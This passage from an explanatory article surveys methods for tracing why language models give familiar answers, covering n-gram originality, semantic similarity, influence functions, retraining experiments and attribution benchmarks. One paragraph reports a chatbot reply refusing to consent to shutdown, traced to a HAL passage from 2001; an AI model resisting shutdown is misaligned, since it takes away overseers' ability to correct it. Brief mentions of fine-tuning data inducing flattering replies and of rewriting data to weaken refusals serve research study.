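This is the harmonic mean of originality and quality, which is low if either one is low. A text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 gets 0.18, while an ordinary average would give it 0.5. Originality here is the fraction of five-word runs in the text that do not occur in the corpus. The sentence about beekeepers contains eight such runs, three of which occur in the corpus, so its originality is 5/8. Counting words instead would give 5/12, because only 5 of its 12 words lie outside the shared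 run.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested OLMo and Pythia models, whose training text is public, on 250 prompts for each of three tasks. They also tried asking the instruction-tuned OLMo model for rare, high-quality output and giving it three rounds of denial prompting, which bans concepts from earlier answers.

| Task | Prompt | Quality | Unseen runs of six words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Ordinary | 0.85 | 68% |
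| | Request for novelty | 0.78 | 69% |
| | Denial prompting | 0.74 | 73% |
| Lines of poetry | Ordinary | 0.62 | 87% |
| | Request for novelty | 0.59 | 90% |
| | Denial prompting | 0.59 | 90% |
| Unusual uses of objects | Ordinary | 0.62 | 78% |
| | Request for novelty | 0.55 | 77% |
| | Denial prompting | 0.56 | 78% |

The requests barely changed the originality of the wording and lowered quality on every task. The model is small and several generations old, so the result may not hold for current models. Originality rose steadily with sampling temperature, but beyond some point quality fell so much that the combined score fell too.

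The paper's figures only partly support its conclusion that models write less novel text than people. The instruction-tuned model scored higher than the reference answers on poetry and slightly higher on stories for runs of four and five words, but well below them on uses of objects. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the reference stories, so the comparison for that task isn't with people.

The studies also disagree about post-training. Padmakumar and colleagues found more unseen n-grams after post-training, while Lu, Sclar and colleagues had found a 30% lower Creativity Index. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the reference text may explain the disagreement, because they searched the models' own training data and the earlier study searched a general web collection. When Lu, Sclar and colleagues counted paraphrases as well as exact matches, the drop shrank to 9%, which means that much of the original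 drop came from exact matches.

Adding quality to the score removes nonsense from the top of the ranking, but it doesn't solve the *Romeo and Juliet* problem, because a well-written retelling in new words would score high on both quality and novelty.

### Comparing meaning instead of words

*LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* addresses paraphrases by searching for similar meaning, in three steps:

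1. A program retrieves the 100 passages in the pretraining text whose embeddings are closest to the output.
2. It cuts the output and these passages into chunks of 50 to 500 tokens and gives each chunk of the output a score for its closest match.
3. It divides each score by the median score for human writing of a similar kind, so a result above 1 means the output is closer to the pretraining text than human writing is.

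The study applied this to two generations of SmolLM, with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Text the models wrote without a passage to continue was closer to the pretraining text than their continuations were. Instruction tuning moved outputs further from the pretraining text, which agrees with Padmakumar and colleagues. In the second generation, the smaller models' outputs were further from the pretraining text than the larger models' outputs.

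Since errors can look novel, the comparisons on specific tasks included only answers judged correct. This filter isn't perfect, and it accepted both models' answers when they were asked what happens if you swallow gum. The base model replied that it isn't harmful and scored 4.88, far closer to the pretraining text than the reference answer. The instruction-tuned model's reply was novel, scoring 0.51, but it warned that gum can block the digestive system, while the reference answer was that gum passes through.

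Even this method might miss the resemblance between the ice miners' story and Romeo and Juliet. It compares passages of at most 500 tokens, and a scene in a mine on a distant moon may not resemble any single passage about Verona, even if the two plots match step by step. The closest passage may also be obscure, so a high similarity score doesn't show a pull toward famous examples. To measure that pull, a researcher could summarise each story without its names or setting and compare the summary with summaries of a fixed list of famous plots. The researcher would need to do the same with stories written by people, as a reference.

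### Do models just name the most frequent word?

Coverage can't explain one-word answers, because nearly every ordinary word occurs in the training text. But some words occur far more often than others, so the simplest explanation for a default answer is that models name the most frequent word. Parikh tested this on the One-Word Census. The candidates for each category were all the answers that any model had given, and their frequencies came from a word list compiled from several collections of text.

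The most frequent word was the models' favourite in only 14 of the 96 categories. If models chose words in proportion to their frequency, the favourite would have had an average share of 12%, but its actual share was 63%. Potato, for example, is about three times as common in text as carrot, so a model choosing between the two by frequency would produce potato about three-quarters of the time. Potato came up only four times in 828 vegetable answers. *Serendipity*, the favourite when models could pick any word, ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words they gave.

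Within a category, more common words still tended to be given as answers more often, with an average correlation of 0.30 and a positive correlation in 82 of 95 categories. But frequency doesn't explain why one answer dominates, since the most popular answer's share was almost unrelated to how common the word is (a correlation of 0.08).

Parikh argues that the test favours the frequency explanation, partly because the counts include other meanings of a word. However, those meanings can affect the result in either direction. The count for *apple* includes the company, but the count for *orange* includes the colour, which makes it harder for *apple* to come first.

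Counting phrases in a model's own training text, with an index like infini-gram, could show whether frequency in context does better. For example, *carrot* may be more common than *potato* after "a vegetable such as".

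## Can influence functions find the documents behind a familiar answer?

Unlike text matching, influence functions can estimate how much the probability of the story about the ice miners would change if the model's training data had not included *Romeo and Juliet*.

The direct way to test whether a document influenced an answer is to retrain the model without it. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such a test for 50 training examples and GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Because training involves chance, the test used 50 random seeds. Each seed needed one run on all the data and 50 runs that each left out one example, for a total of 2,550 runs. Nobody could do this for a large model and billions of documents, so influence functions estimate the result from the trained model.

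### Deriving the formula

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its loss on a document measures how badly it predicts the text. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases, so it shows which way training on the document would move the parameters. The Hessian is a table of how the gradient, averaged over the training data, changes as the parameters change. It shows how tightly the data constrain the parameters.

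1. Training finds the parameters with the lowest average loss over N documents. At that point the average gradient is zero, because the documents' pushes cancel out.
2. Give document z a small extra weight ε. The parameters settle at a new point, where the average gradient + ε × the gradient of z = 0.
3. Moving the parameters by a small amount Δ changes the average gradient by H × Δ, where H is the Hessian. The pushes therefore cancel again when Δ = −ε × H⁻¹ × the gradient of z. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts a push into a movement.
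4. Removing the document means setting ε to −1/N, so the parameters move by (1/N) × H⁻¹ × the gradient of z.
5. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the output's log-probability gives the change in the output:

change in log-probability ≈ (1/N) × (gradient of the output's log-probability) · H⁻¹ (gradient of the document's loss)

A negative result means the output becomes less likely without the document. Researchers usually reverse the sign, so documents that support the output get positive influence scores.

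The formula also works for a "model" with a single parameter, θ, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising the average of the squared loss, (x − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 4. The gradient of the loss on 10 is −2 × (10 − 4) = −12, the Hessian is 2, and the gradient of the output is 1 because the output is θ itself. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will shift the mean by ¼ × 1 × ½ × (−12) = −1.5. The true shift is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

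The prediction falls short because the formula is still based on four numbers when only three remain. Multiplying −1.5 by 4/3 gives exactly −2. This error is negligible for one document among billions, but it can be very large when many documents are removed together.

### Approximations for large models

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, that is 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, describe the main substitutes:

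| Method | What replaces the Hessian |
|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing. The method compares the document's gradient directly with the output's |
| TrackStar | Average products of compressed gradients, from both the training data and the outputs under study |
| K-FAC | Two small tables per layer of the network, one from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs |
| EK-FAC | The K-FAC tables, with a correction to the scale along each of their main directions |

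K-FAC saves space. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries, while the two small tables have a million each. The method relies on the assumptions that the layers don't interact and that a layer's inputs are unrelated to the gradients at its outputs.

Influence functions also require a gradient for every candidate document. Computing these gradients for a whole training set takes about as much compute as pretraining, according to Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. To avoid this, they tried scoring only the 10,000 passages that share the most distinctive words with the output, which misses any source with different wording. They also tried searching a random sample of the training data, which may leave out the most influential documents.

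The derivation also makes assumptions that don't hold for language models. It assumes that training reached a single lowest point, but developers usually stop earlier, and many different parameter settings can fit the data equally well. Researchers therefore add a term that keeps the calculation stable. With this term, the formula estimates how the finished model would shift if the document counted slightly more, while the model's parameters and predictions stayed close to what they are now. It doesn't estimate the effect of retraining from the start without the document, so it can't show whether the model would have learned the same thing from other documents.

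### From 52 billion parameters to five million documents

Frank Hampel introduced influence functions to statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017. For several years, researchers could use them only on fairly small networks. Grosse and colleagues then used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. On a model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC's estimates were about as accurate as those of an older, much slower method, and more accurate than a plain comparison of gradients.

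In one of the replies studied, a chatbot refused to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages only shared words with the reply, such as *continue* and *existing*. For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which Hal, the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, pleads with the crew to stay. The next was about a man close to death in a desert.

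The ranking shows that the passage supports the reply. The reason appears to be that Hal is one of the most famous computers in fiction, but an equally fitting story about an unknown computer might support the reply just as much. The scores also describe pretrained models smaller than the chatbot that wrote the reply.

Grosse and colleagues examined replies from a 22-billion-parameter model and found that no single passage dominated the influence scores. The top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the reply. A list of the ten most influential documents may therefore leave out most of what shaped a reply.

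Word order mattered too. A sentence that put "the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" before his name strongly influenced the model's ability to complete that phrase with the name. When the name came first, the influence was much lower, and deleting the description did not change it. If this holds for categories, "trees such as oaks" should do more to make *oak* a default answer to "Name a tree" than "the oak is a tree" does.

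*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) ranked five million documents by their influence on answers from two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. Answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared there. Instead, the top documents often showed how to solve problems of the same kind, and a document that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence answers to the others.

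Inventing a board game could resemble recalling a fact or doing a calculation. If it resembles recall, the rules of gomoku should rank near the top for Starline. If it resembles calculation, the top documents may be rulebooks for many different games, with no single source to find. Ruis and colleagues did not study creative tasks. They also used a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, so they could have missed rare but important documents.

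### Testing the rankings against known sources

A ranking can look convincing and still be wrong, because almost any document that resembles the output seems a plausible source. Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on things that a model had demonstrably learned from particular sentences:

1. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact and removed the sentences that contained it from the training data.
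2. They trained one model on all the data and another without those sentences.
3. They kept the test cases in which the full model preferred the correct sentence and the other model did not.
4. For each case, they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set.

They ranked the sentences by each one's influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect version. They compared the results with BM25, a keyword search that favours documents containing a query's rarer words.

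| Pattern | Correct and incorrect versions | Best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| *There* with a quantity | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Worse |
| Question word order | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | At most 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | At most 51% | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
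| Facts, mixed public-domain text | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Same kind of pair | 26% | Worse |

K-FAC did best on the four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest overall. The low figures for facts are discouraging for tracing familiar answers, because *oak* in reply to "Name a tree" resembles a fact more than a rule of grammar. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to a step that rescales all gradients to the same length, which gives more weight to a single name in a very short text.

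The keyword comparison for facts is also less favourable to influence functions than it looks. The two versions of a fact differ only in the answer, so subtracting their keyword scores cancels the words they share and leaves a search for only the answer. When the researchers ranked sentences by the correct version only, keyword search improved substantially.

These percentages may understate how well influence functions work, because a model can learn a pattern from sentences that don't contain it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested such indirect sources for 15 grammatical patterns. They set aside the sentences that contained a pattern, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than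 when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. It also fell more than when they removed sentences chosen by keyword search. So influence functions can find real sources that text matching misses, at least when the sources form a large group and the model is small (about 67 million parameters in this study).

Results for larger models are less encouraging. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that the method performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in the approximate Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had reached a minimum. Their most basic objection is that a model's parameters can change without changing its behaviour.

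### Thousands of copies of the same story

Famous works pose a special problem because they appear many times in the training data. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Removing one copy of such a common text would change almost nothing, even if the model learned everything about it from the copies together.

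The example with the mean shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose the data are 1, 2, 3 and a thousand copies of 10. The mean is 9.976. The formula correctly predicts that removing one 10 would lower it by only about 0.00002. Adding up this prediction for all thousand copies gives a shift of −0.02, but removing them all would actually lower the mean to 2, a shift of almost −8. Each copy has a tiny gradient because the estimate already fits it well.

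Influence scores can also be low for a passage that a language model has learned almost perfectly. When Grosse and colleagues traced famous quotations, the 100 most influential passages all contained near-identical text, so the ranking found the right source. But for the first sentence of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, the top score was only 0.009, meaning that one more copy would make the rest of the sentence about 0.9% more likely. For the Gettysburg Address, the top score was 0.452, or 57% more likely. Some of the difference may be due to length, since the model had to complete a much longer passage of the speech. The low score does not show that the model barely depends on Tolstoy's text.

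Copies strengthen learning. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) scores how closely a fine-tuned model reproduced each record's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Records with near-duplicates in the training data scored 0.499, compared with 0.086 for records that appeared once and 0.062 for records the model had never seen. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) varies one property of the training data at a time and finds that both redundancy and distracting documents make attribution methods worse at identifying sources.

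It is more useful to estimate how the output would change if the whole group of copies were removed. The usual estimate adds up the copies' individual scores, which failed for the thousand tens. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for how each pair of examples interacts. The new estimates came much closer to the results of retraining without the group, but they were tested on small classifiers and similar networks, not on language models. Removing every copy of a famous work is also a much larger change than such corrections can easily handle. For the thousand tens, even a second-order version of the formula predicts a shift of only −0.05.

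Researchers also have to decide which documents belong in the group. N-gram coverage can help find copies of *Romeo and Juliet*, but not all the summaries, parodies and films with the same plot. If the group contains only copies of the play, the model could still have learned the story from these other sources, and the estimate would understate the play's importance.

### Looking for ideas instead of wording

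An influence score for one particular reply depends partly on its exact words. For the ice miners' story, documents about ice or mining might score highly because the model had to predict those words too. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by measuring influence on a concept inside the model. They find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the concept, such as evil. In the influence formula, they then replace the gradient of the output's probability with the gradient of the activity along that direction. The result estimates which documents make the model represent the concept more strongly.

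Concept Influence was tested on fine-tuning data that made models give malicious or flattering replies. Half of the examples in each dataset contained something wrong, such as bad medical advice, and the rest were harmless. In the main tests, Concept Influence was the best of four methods at choosing which examples to remove to weaken the unwanted behaviour, or keep to strengthen it. A shortcut that measures how strongly each training example activates the concept was 20 times faster and often nearly as good. But it doesn't estimate what the model learned from an example, so a document could score high merely because it is about the right subject.

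To trace a plot, a researcher could look for a direction that responds to stories about lovers from feuding families, whatever the setting, then search for documents that strengthen it. But Kowal and colleagues studied broad traits, and a plot may not have such a direction. Even if it does, the researcher would have to separate the influence of Shakespeare's play from that of other stories with the same theme.

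Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, approach open-ended text from the other end. They ask how learning the output would affect the model's predictions of its training data:

1. Make two copies of the model.
2. Train one briefly to make the output more likely, and the other to make it less likely.
3. Measure how well each copy predicts every passage in the training data.
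4. Rank the passages by the size of the difference between the two copies.

This relies on the hypothesis that if a passage would help the model produce the output, the output would also help the model predict that passage.

A story can mix facts, style and plot from many places, so there is no answer key listing its true source passages. Berdoz and colleagues therefore trained the original model for one step on the top-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the output changed, in either direction. The table gives the average percent change for small models trained on Wikipedia and on literature. Gecko is a search method based on embeddings.

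| Method | Wikipedia, top passage | Wikipedia, top 20 | Literature, top passage | Literature, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 2 | 9 | 43 | 43 |
| Keyword search | 159 | 68 | 76 | 104 |
| TrackStar | 4 | 10 | 62 | 61 |
| Gecko | 44 | 15 | 128 | 259 |
| Bidirectional method | 134 | 77 | 98 | 471 |

Keyword search found the best single passage for factual text, while the new method did much better with 20 literary passages. This fits the idea that a style comes from many passages, whereas a fact may come from one. The researchers also removed the new method's top passages for only four literary outputs and retrained the model. This reduced the likelihood of those outputs more than removing passages chosen by other methods, but the sample was very small and the literary model had only 2 million tokens of training text.

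The method is also limited as a measure of pull because it ignores the sign of the difference, so a passage that makes an output less likely can rank as high as one that makes it more likely. A study of famous answers would need to keep the sign.

### Deleting or rewriting influential examples

If influential documents produce a familiar answer, changing them should change the answer. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on supervised fine-tuning examples. The behaviour they studied was declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. For each of four models, they selected 2.5% of the examples by influence and deleted them, doubled their weight, or rewrote their responses.

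Deletion and doubling had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from what the scores predicted. Rewriting the responses worked much better. The models declined to answer more often when the new responses were refusals, and less often when they were attempts to answer. Rewriting influential examples also had a larger effect than rewriting random ones.

The pattern was similar for refusing harmful requests. One model scored 0.841 on the HarmBench safety test. Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal lowered the score to 0.825, while deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the supposedly supportive examples to discourage refusal lowered the score to 0.416, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.631.

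Deletion worked for Dai and colleagues but not in the fine-tuning study. A plausible reason is that Dai and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so the deleted sentences had been an important source of what the models knew. The models in the fine-tuning study may have learned to decline during pretraining, which the deletions did not change. Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained models, but the unwanted behaviour came largely from the data they were filtering.

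Famous examples probably behave more like the case in which deletion failed, because a model can learn about them from many places, so rewriting passages would be a more promising experiment than deleting them. A researcher could replace *oak* with *hornbeam* in the most influential passages, retrain the model and ask it to name a tree. If it answered *hornbeam*, that would show that those passages can teach a new default, but not that they had taught the old one, because rewriting adds information as well as removing it.

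### Comparing a famous answer with an obscure one

Finding that documents about oaks influence the answer *oak* would be no surprise. Documents about hornbeams presumably influence *hornbeam* too. To study the pull of a famous answer, a researcher has to compare it with an obscure answer that is just as good:

contrast = influence on the famous answer − influence on the obscure answer

This is the same subtraction that Sindlinger and colleagues used for correct and incorrect sentences. With log-probabilities, it estimates how much a document changes the odds of one answer against the other. Three invented documents show why it helps:

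| Document | Influence on *oak* | Influence on *hornbeam* | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| General guide to trees | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Essay calling the oak the king of trees | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| Field notes on hornbeams | 0.002 | 0.025 | −0.023 |

Ranking documents by their influence on *oak* alone puts the general guide first, although the guide supports *oak* and *hornbeam* almost equally. The essay comes first when documents are ranked by how much they favor *oak* over *hornbeam*. One more copy of the essay would raise the odds of *oak* against *hornbeam* by about 2%.

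No published study appears to have made this comparison between famous and obscure answers. A reasonable design would have four steps:

1. Take famous answers from category norms and pair each with an obscure answer that is equally correct. For stories, people would have to judge that the two plots are equally good.
2. Compute each document's influence on both answers and subtract. Any rescaling of the individual scores should wait until after the subtraction, or the result no longer estimates a change in odds.
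3. Group the near-copies, then label the top documents by type, such as copies of a famous work, retellings, and lists of typical examples.
4. Remove or rewrite the top groups, retrain, and compare the change in the odds with the effect of doing the same to random documents.

The last step matters because the near-copy problem affects the two answers differently. If the model already expects *oak* in most passages that mention it, each passage will have a small gradient, while a rare passage about hornbeams may have a large one. Comparing scores document by document could therefore make the famous answer's sources look weaker. Retraining without whole groups of documents avoids this, but is currently practical only for small models. Small models may also give a different answer from large ones, since as the models grew, the passages that influenced the chatbot's reply shifted from sharing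 words with it to sharing themes.

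## Do the three kinds of measurement agree?

Repeated sampling, text matching and influence functions estimate different things, so their results for the same answer can seem to conflict even when each is correct.

| | Repeated sampling | Text matching | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | How often a model gives each answer | How much of an answer's wording occurs in a collection of text | How an answer's probability would change if a document counted slightly more or less |
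| Needs | Answers only | Answers and the training text, or web text as a substitute | Training text, weights and gradients |
| Cost | About a cent per short story | Seconds per answer, once an index exists | Up to hours on many processors per answer |
| Typical false positive | Answers repeat because the question has few good answers | A stock phrase matches many unrelated documents | A long or repetitive document scores high |
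| Typical false negative | A plot repeats under different names | A paraphrase shares no wording with its source | A very common text scores low because the model already knows it well |

Hamilton and Mimno paid $180 for 20,000 stories from four small models. Influence functions are far more expensive. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) needed about an hour on 16 graphics processors to score 100,000 documents for one prompt, with a model of about a billion parameters. At that rate, scoring a billion documents would take more than a year. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) stored a compressed gradient for each of 365 million passages. The resulting index takes up 87 terabytes but can be reused for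 any later prompt.

### Do text matching and influence functions pick the same documents?

Repeated sampling doesn't identify sources, so only the other two methods can be compared on this. Anders and colleagues compared them on 100 prompts, such as "A cat's favorite activity is usually...". Six small models completed each prompt, and the researchers ranked 100,000 documents by keyword search (BM25) and by influence on the completion. For OLMo 2, the two rankings shared an average of 11 of their top 100 documents. That is far more than the 0.1 expected by chance, but most of the top documents still differed. Agreement ranged from none to almost complete, depending on the prompt. When the researchers left out the Hessian and compared gradients directly, the overlap fell from 11 documents to one.

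The agreement was also stronger in one direction than the other. When Anders and colleagues paired a top document from keyword search with a random one, the top document had the higher influence score 83% of the time. When they paired a top document by influence score with a random one, the top document had the higher keyword score only 63% of the time, against 50% by chance. A researcher who saves money by computing influence only for keyword matches could therefore miss many influential documents.

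Disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong. When Chang and colleagues traced a model's answers to factual questions back to training passages, keyword search put a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 85% of questions, and their influence method, TrackStar, did so for 52%. But when they trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability about two and a half times as much as keyword search's did. This second test favours influence methods, which are designed to predict the effect of such a step. Even so, keyword search beat TrackStar in a similar test by Berdoz and colleagues on Wikipedia-style text, though their version of TrackStar lacked a correction that had helped in Chang and colleagues' study.

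### A comparison of twelve methods

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families:

- **Gradients**, including influence functions.
- **Hidden states**, which are the model's internal activity as it processes a document.
- **Embeddings** from separate models.
- **Word overlap**, including BM25.

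They fine-tuned seven models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets and compared the methods on 1,000 random documents for each combination of model and dataset. One test measured how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, only pairs of word-overlap and embedding methods exceeded 65%, so the pairing of influence functions with BM25 did not.

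This test is lenient because it would count two exactly opposite rankings as perfect agreement. For each query, it first estimates whether high scores from one method go with high or low scores from the other. This may be why influence functions and simpler gradient methods did well on it, even though their full rankings were almost uncorrelated.

Schoenegger and Roth also compared the top five documents from four methods, using Olmo 3. The table gives the number of shared documents for the query with the most overlap in each dataset, so typical overlap is lower.

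| Methods | Facts | Maths | Code | Reading | Mixed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients and BM25 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradients and embeddings | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Gradients and hidden states | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| BM25 and embeddings | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| BM25 and hidden states | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Embeddings and hidden states | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

In four of the five datasets, gradients and BM25 never shared more than one document, which is no better than chance. By a rough calculation, two unrelated rankings of 1,000 documents would share one of their top five for about 25 queries in 1,000.

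However, these are raw gradients without the Hessian, and Anders and colleagues also found that raw gradients agreed little with keyword search. The use of BM25 is unusual here because two documents count as similar if their keyword scores against the rest of the dataset are similar, even if they share few keywords. The queries were documents from the datasets, not stories or other text invented by a model. The table therefore can't show how often influence functions and an ordinary keyword search would agree about the source of a story.

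Schoenegger and Roth read the documents and found that BM25 often matched repeated wording in the instructions. The other methods sometimes grouped examples by behaviour instead, for example by putting refusals of harmful requests together with statements about when the model's knowledge ends.

### What different combinations of results would mean

Suppose a researcher gives a model the prompt "Write a short fable about overconfidence" 100 times. The best-known fable on this theme is Aesop's, in which a hare naps during a race and loses to a tortoise.

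**Repetition and text overlap are both high** when, for example, seventy replies are about the hare and the tortoise and contain long passages from published versions. The model has probably memorised a famous text and returns it by default. To call this a pull, the researcher still needs a human reference, and should check that the shared wording is more than a proverb such as "slow and steady wins the race".

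**Repetition can be high when overlap is low.** Seventy replies describe a swift that races a snail, stops to preen and loses, and they share no long run of words with the training text. The story looks like Aesop's fable of the tortoise and the hare in new words, and low overlap doesn't rule out the fable as the source. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) reports that a training passage ranked high in influence on a complete rewrite of it, although the two shared little wording.

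But a repeated answer may have no famous source. A lighthouse appeared in 51% of Hamilton and Mimno's stories. The word "lighthouse" occurred about 3,000 times per million words in the stories, compared with 5.5 in contemporary novels and at most about 10 in the parts of Olmo 3's training text that they checked. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, found that OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo models produced less varied text than their training data contained in comparable contexts. So a model can make a rare answer its default. Comparing plots with a fixed list of famous fables would separate such defaults from answers with a famous source, because the swift and the snail match an entry on the list and a lighthouse keeper doesn't.

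**Repetition is low and overlap is high** if 100 replies tell 100 different fables, but most contain long passages from little-read collections. The model is copying but has no default fable, and the copying shows a pull toward famous examples only if the copied fables are famous. The low repetition could also be due to the small sample. A fable with a 0.5% share would probably appear at most once in 100 replies, but about 5,000 times in a million. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* used about 1.1 million poems because output that seems varied to each user can be repetitive overall.

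**High repetition with influence spread thinly.** Seventy replies are about the hare and the tortoise, but no document accounts for more than a tiny part of the total influence. This can happen with any amount of text overlap. The model may have learned the plot from many retellings and jokes, or it may have learned that the boaster loses from thousands of different fables. Adding up the influence of each of these two groups of documents would help to show which explanation is right.

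Weak measured influence can also be misleading. For facts with at least 10,000 mentions in the training data, Chang and colleagues found that fewer of the top passages stated the fact than for moderately common facts. Errors in the dataset explain part of this, but small gradients for text a model has already learned well may also contribute. The same could happen with Aesop, and grouping the documents wouldn't correct it.

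### A test that combines all three

No published study appears to have applied all three methods to the same outputs. Hamilton and Mimno combined repeated sampling with word counts in the training text but didn't use influence functions. Berdoz and colleagues applied text search and influence methods to the same generated text but didn't measure repetition. Anders and colleagues traced only one completion per prompt from each model.

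A combined test needs a model with public weights and training data, such as OLMo. For the fable prompt, it could work as follows:

1. Ask several hundred people to name a fable, then fix the list of famous fables and the rule for what counts as a match. Ask a second group to write a fable about overconfidence, which gives the human reference.
2. Sample 1,000 replies to the neutral prompt and 1,000 to a version that asks for originality, with several wordings of each, and calculate the pull for both.
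3. Search the training text for the most frequent replies, using both their wording and summaries of their plots. Do the same for rare replies and for the human fables.
4. For a subset of documents, calculate the contrast in influence between the famous fable and an equally good obscure one.
5. Retrain the model without the suspected documents, repeat its post-training and sample again. As a control, retrain it without an equal amount of text from other fables.

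The subset in step 4 should include keyword matches, documents similar in meaning, and random documents. The subtraction may matter less for some answers than for others. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by influence on the correct version alone, the results were similar for facts and two grammatical patterns, but much worse for the other two patterns.

Step 5 is the decisive test because it changes the training data instead of estimating what a change would do. If the share of hare-and-tortoise stories falls from 70% to 10% but stays near 70% in the control, the model depended on the removed documents. Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one random seed, but this test should use several to show how much the share varies by chance.

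A share that doesn't fall is harder to interpret, because the removal may have missed some sources. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) removed all exact copies of passages that a model could complete word for word, then trained a new model, which could still complete about 40% of them. When they also removed approximate matches, that figure fell to about 1%. Finding every retelling of a plot would be harder than finding approximate copies of a passage.

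The influence scores may also have identified the wrong documents. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attempt to make a small model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by a third, but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd words in harmless text.

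Removing the documents could also cause displacement, so the researcher should check all the replies, not only those about the hare. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed text about Warsaw, their model could correctly name Prague as the Czech capital for the first time, because Warsaw no longer competed with it as an answer.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, but one training run can serve several experiments. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten at once while training models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The experiments changed 1.8% of the training data in total and reproduced the findings of five earlier studies. A researcher could similarly remove the sources of ten famous examples in one run. Bordt and Pawelczyk found negligible interactions between their experiments, but those covered very different subjects, so the ten examples should also come from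 different categories. Removing one famous fable would probably make another more common.

For closed models, outsiders can carry out only the first two steps in full. They can search a web collection in step 3, but a source they don't find there may still be in the private training data. Steps 4 and 5 are impossible without the company's help. If the weights are public but the training data is not, researchers can calculate influence scores for documents they supply themselves. But they can't tell whether the model trained on those documents, and they can't retrain it without them.

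## Does the pull come from pretraining or from later training?

There are two explanations for default answers. The first is that post-training narrows the broad range of answers a model learns in pretraining. The second is that the model already has favourite answers after pretraining, and post-training exposes them by teaching it to answer requests.

How concentrated a model's answers are and which answer is most common can have different origins. Suppose a base model asked for a tree names oak in 30% of its replies, and no other tree in more than 10%. If the finished chatbot names oak 95% of the time, the concentration came from post-training, but the choice of oak came from pretraining. If the chatbot names hornbeam 95% of the time, both the concentration and the choice of tree came from post-training.

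### Elias in the lighthouse

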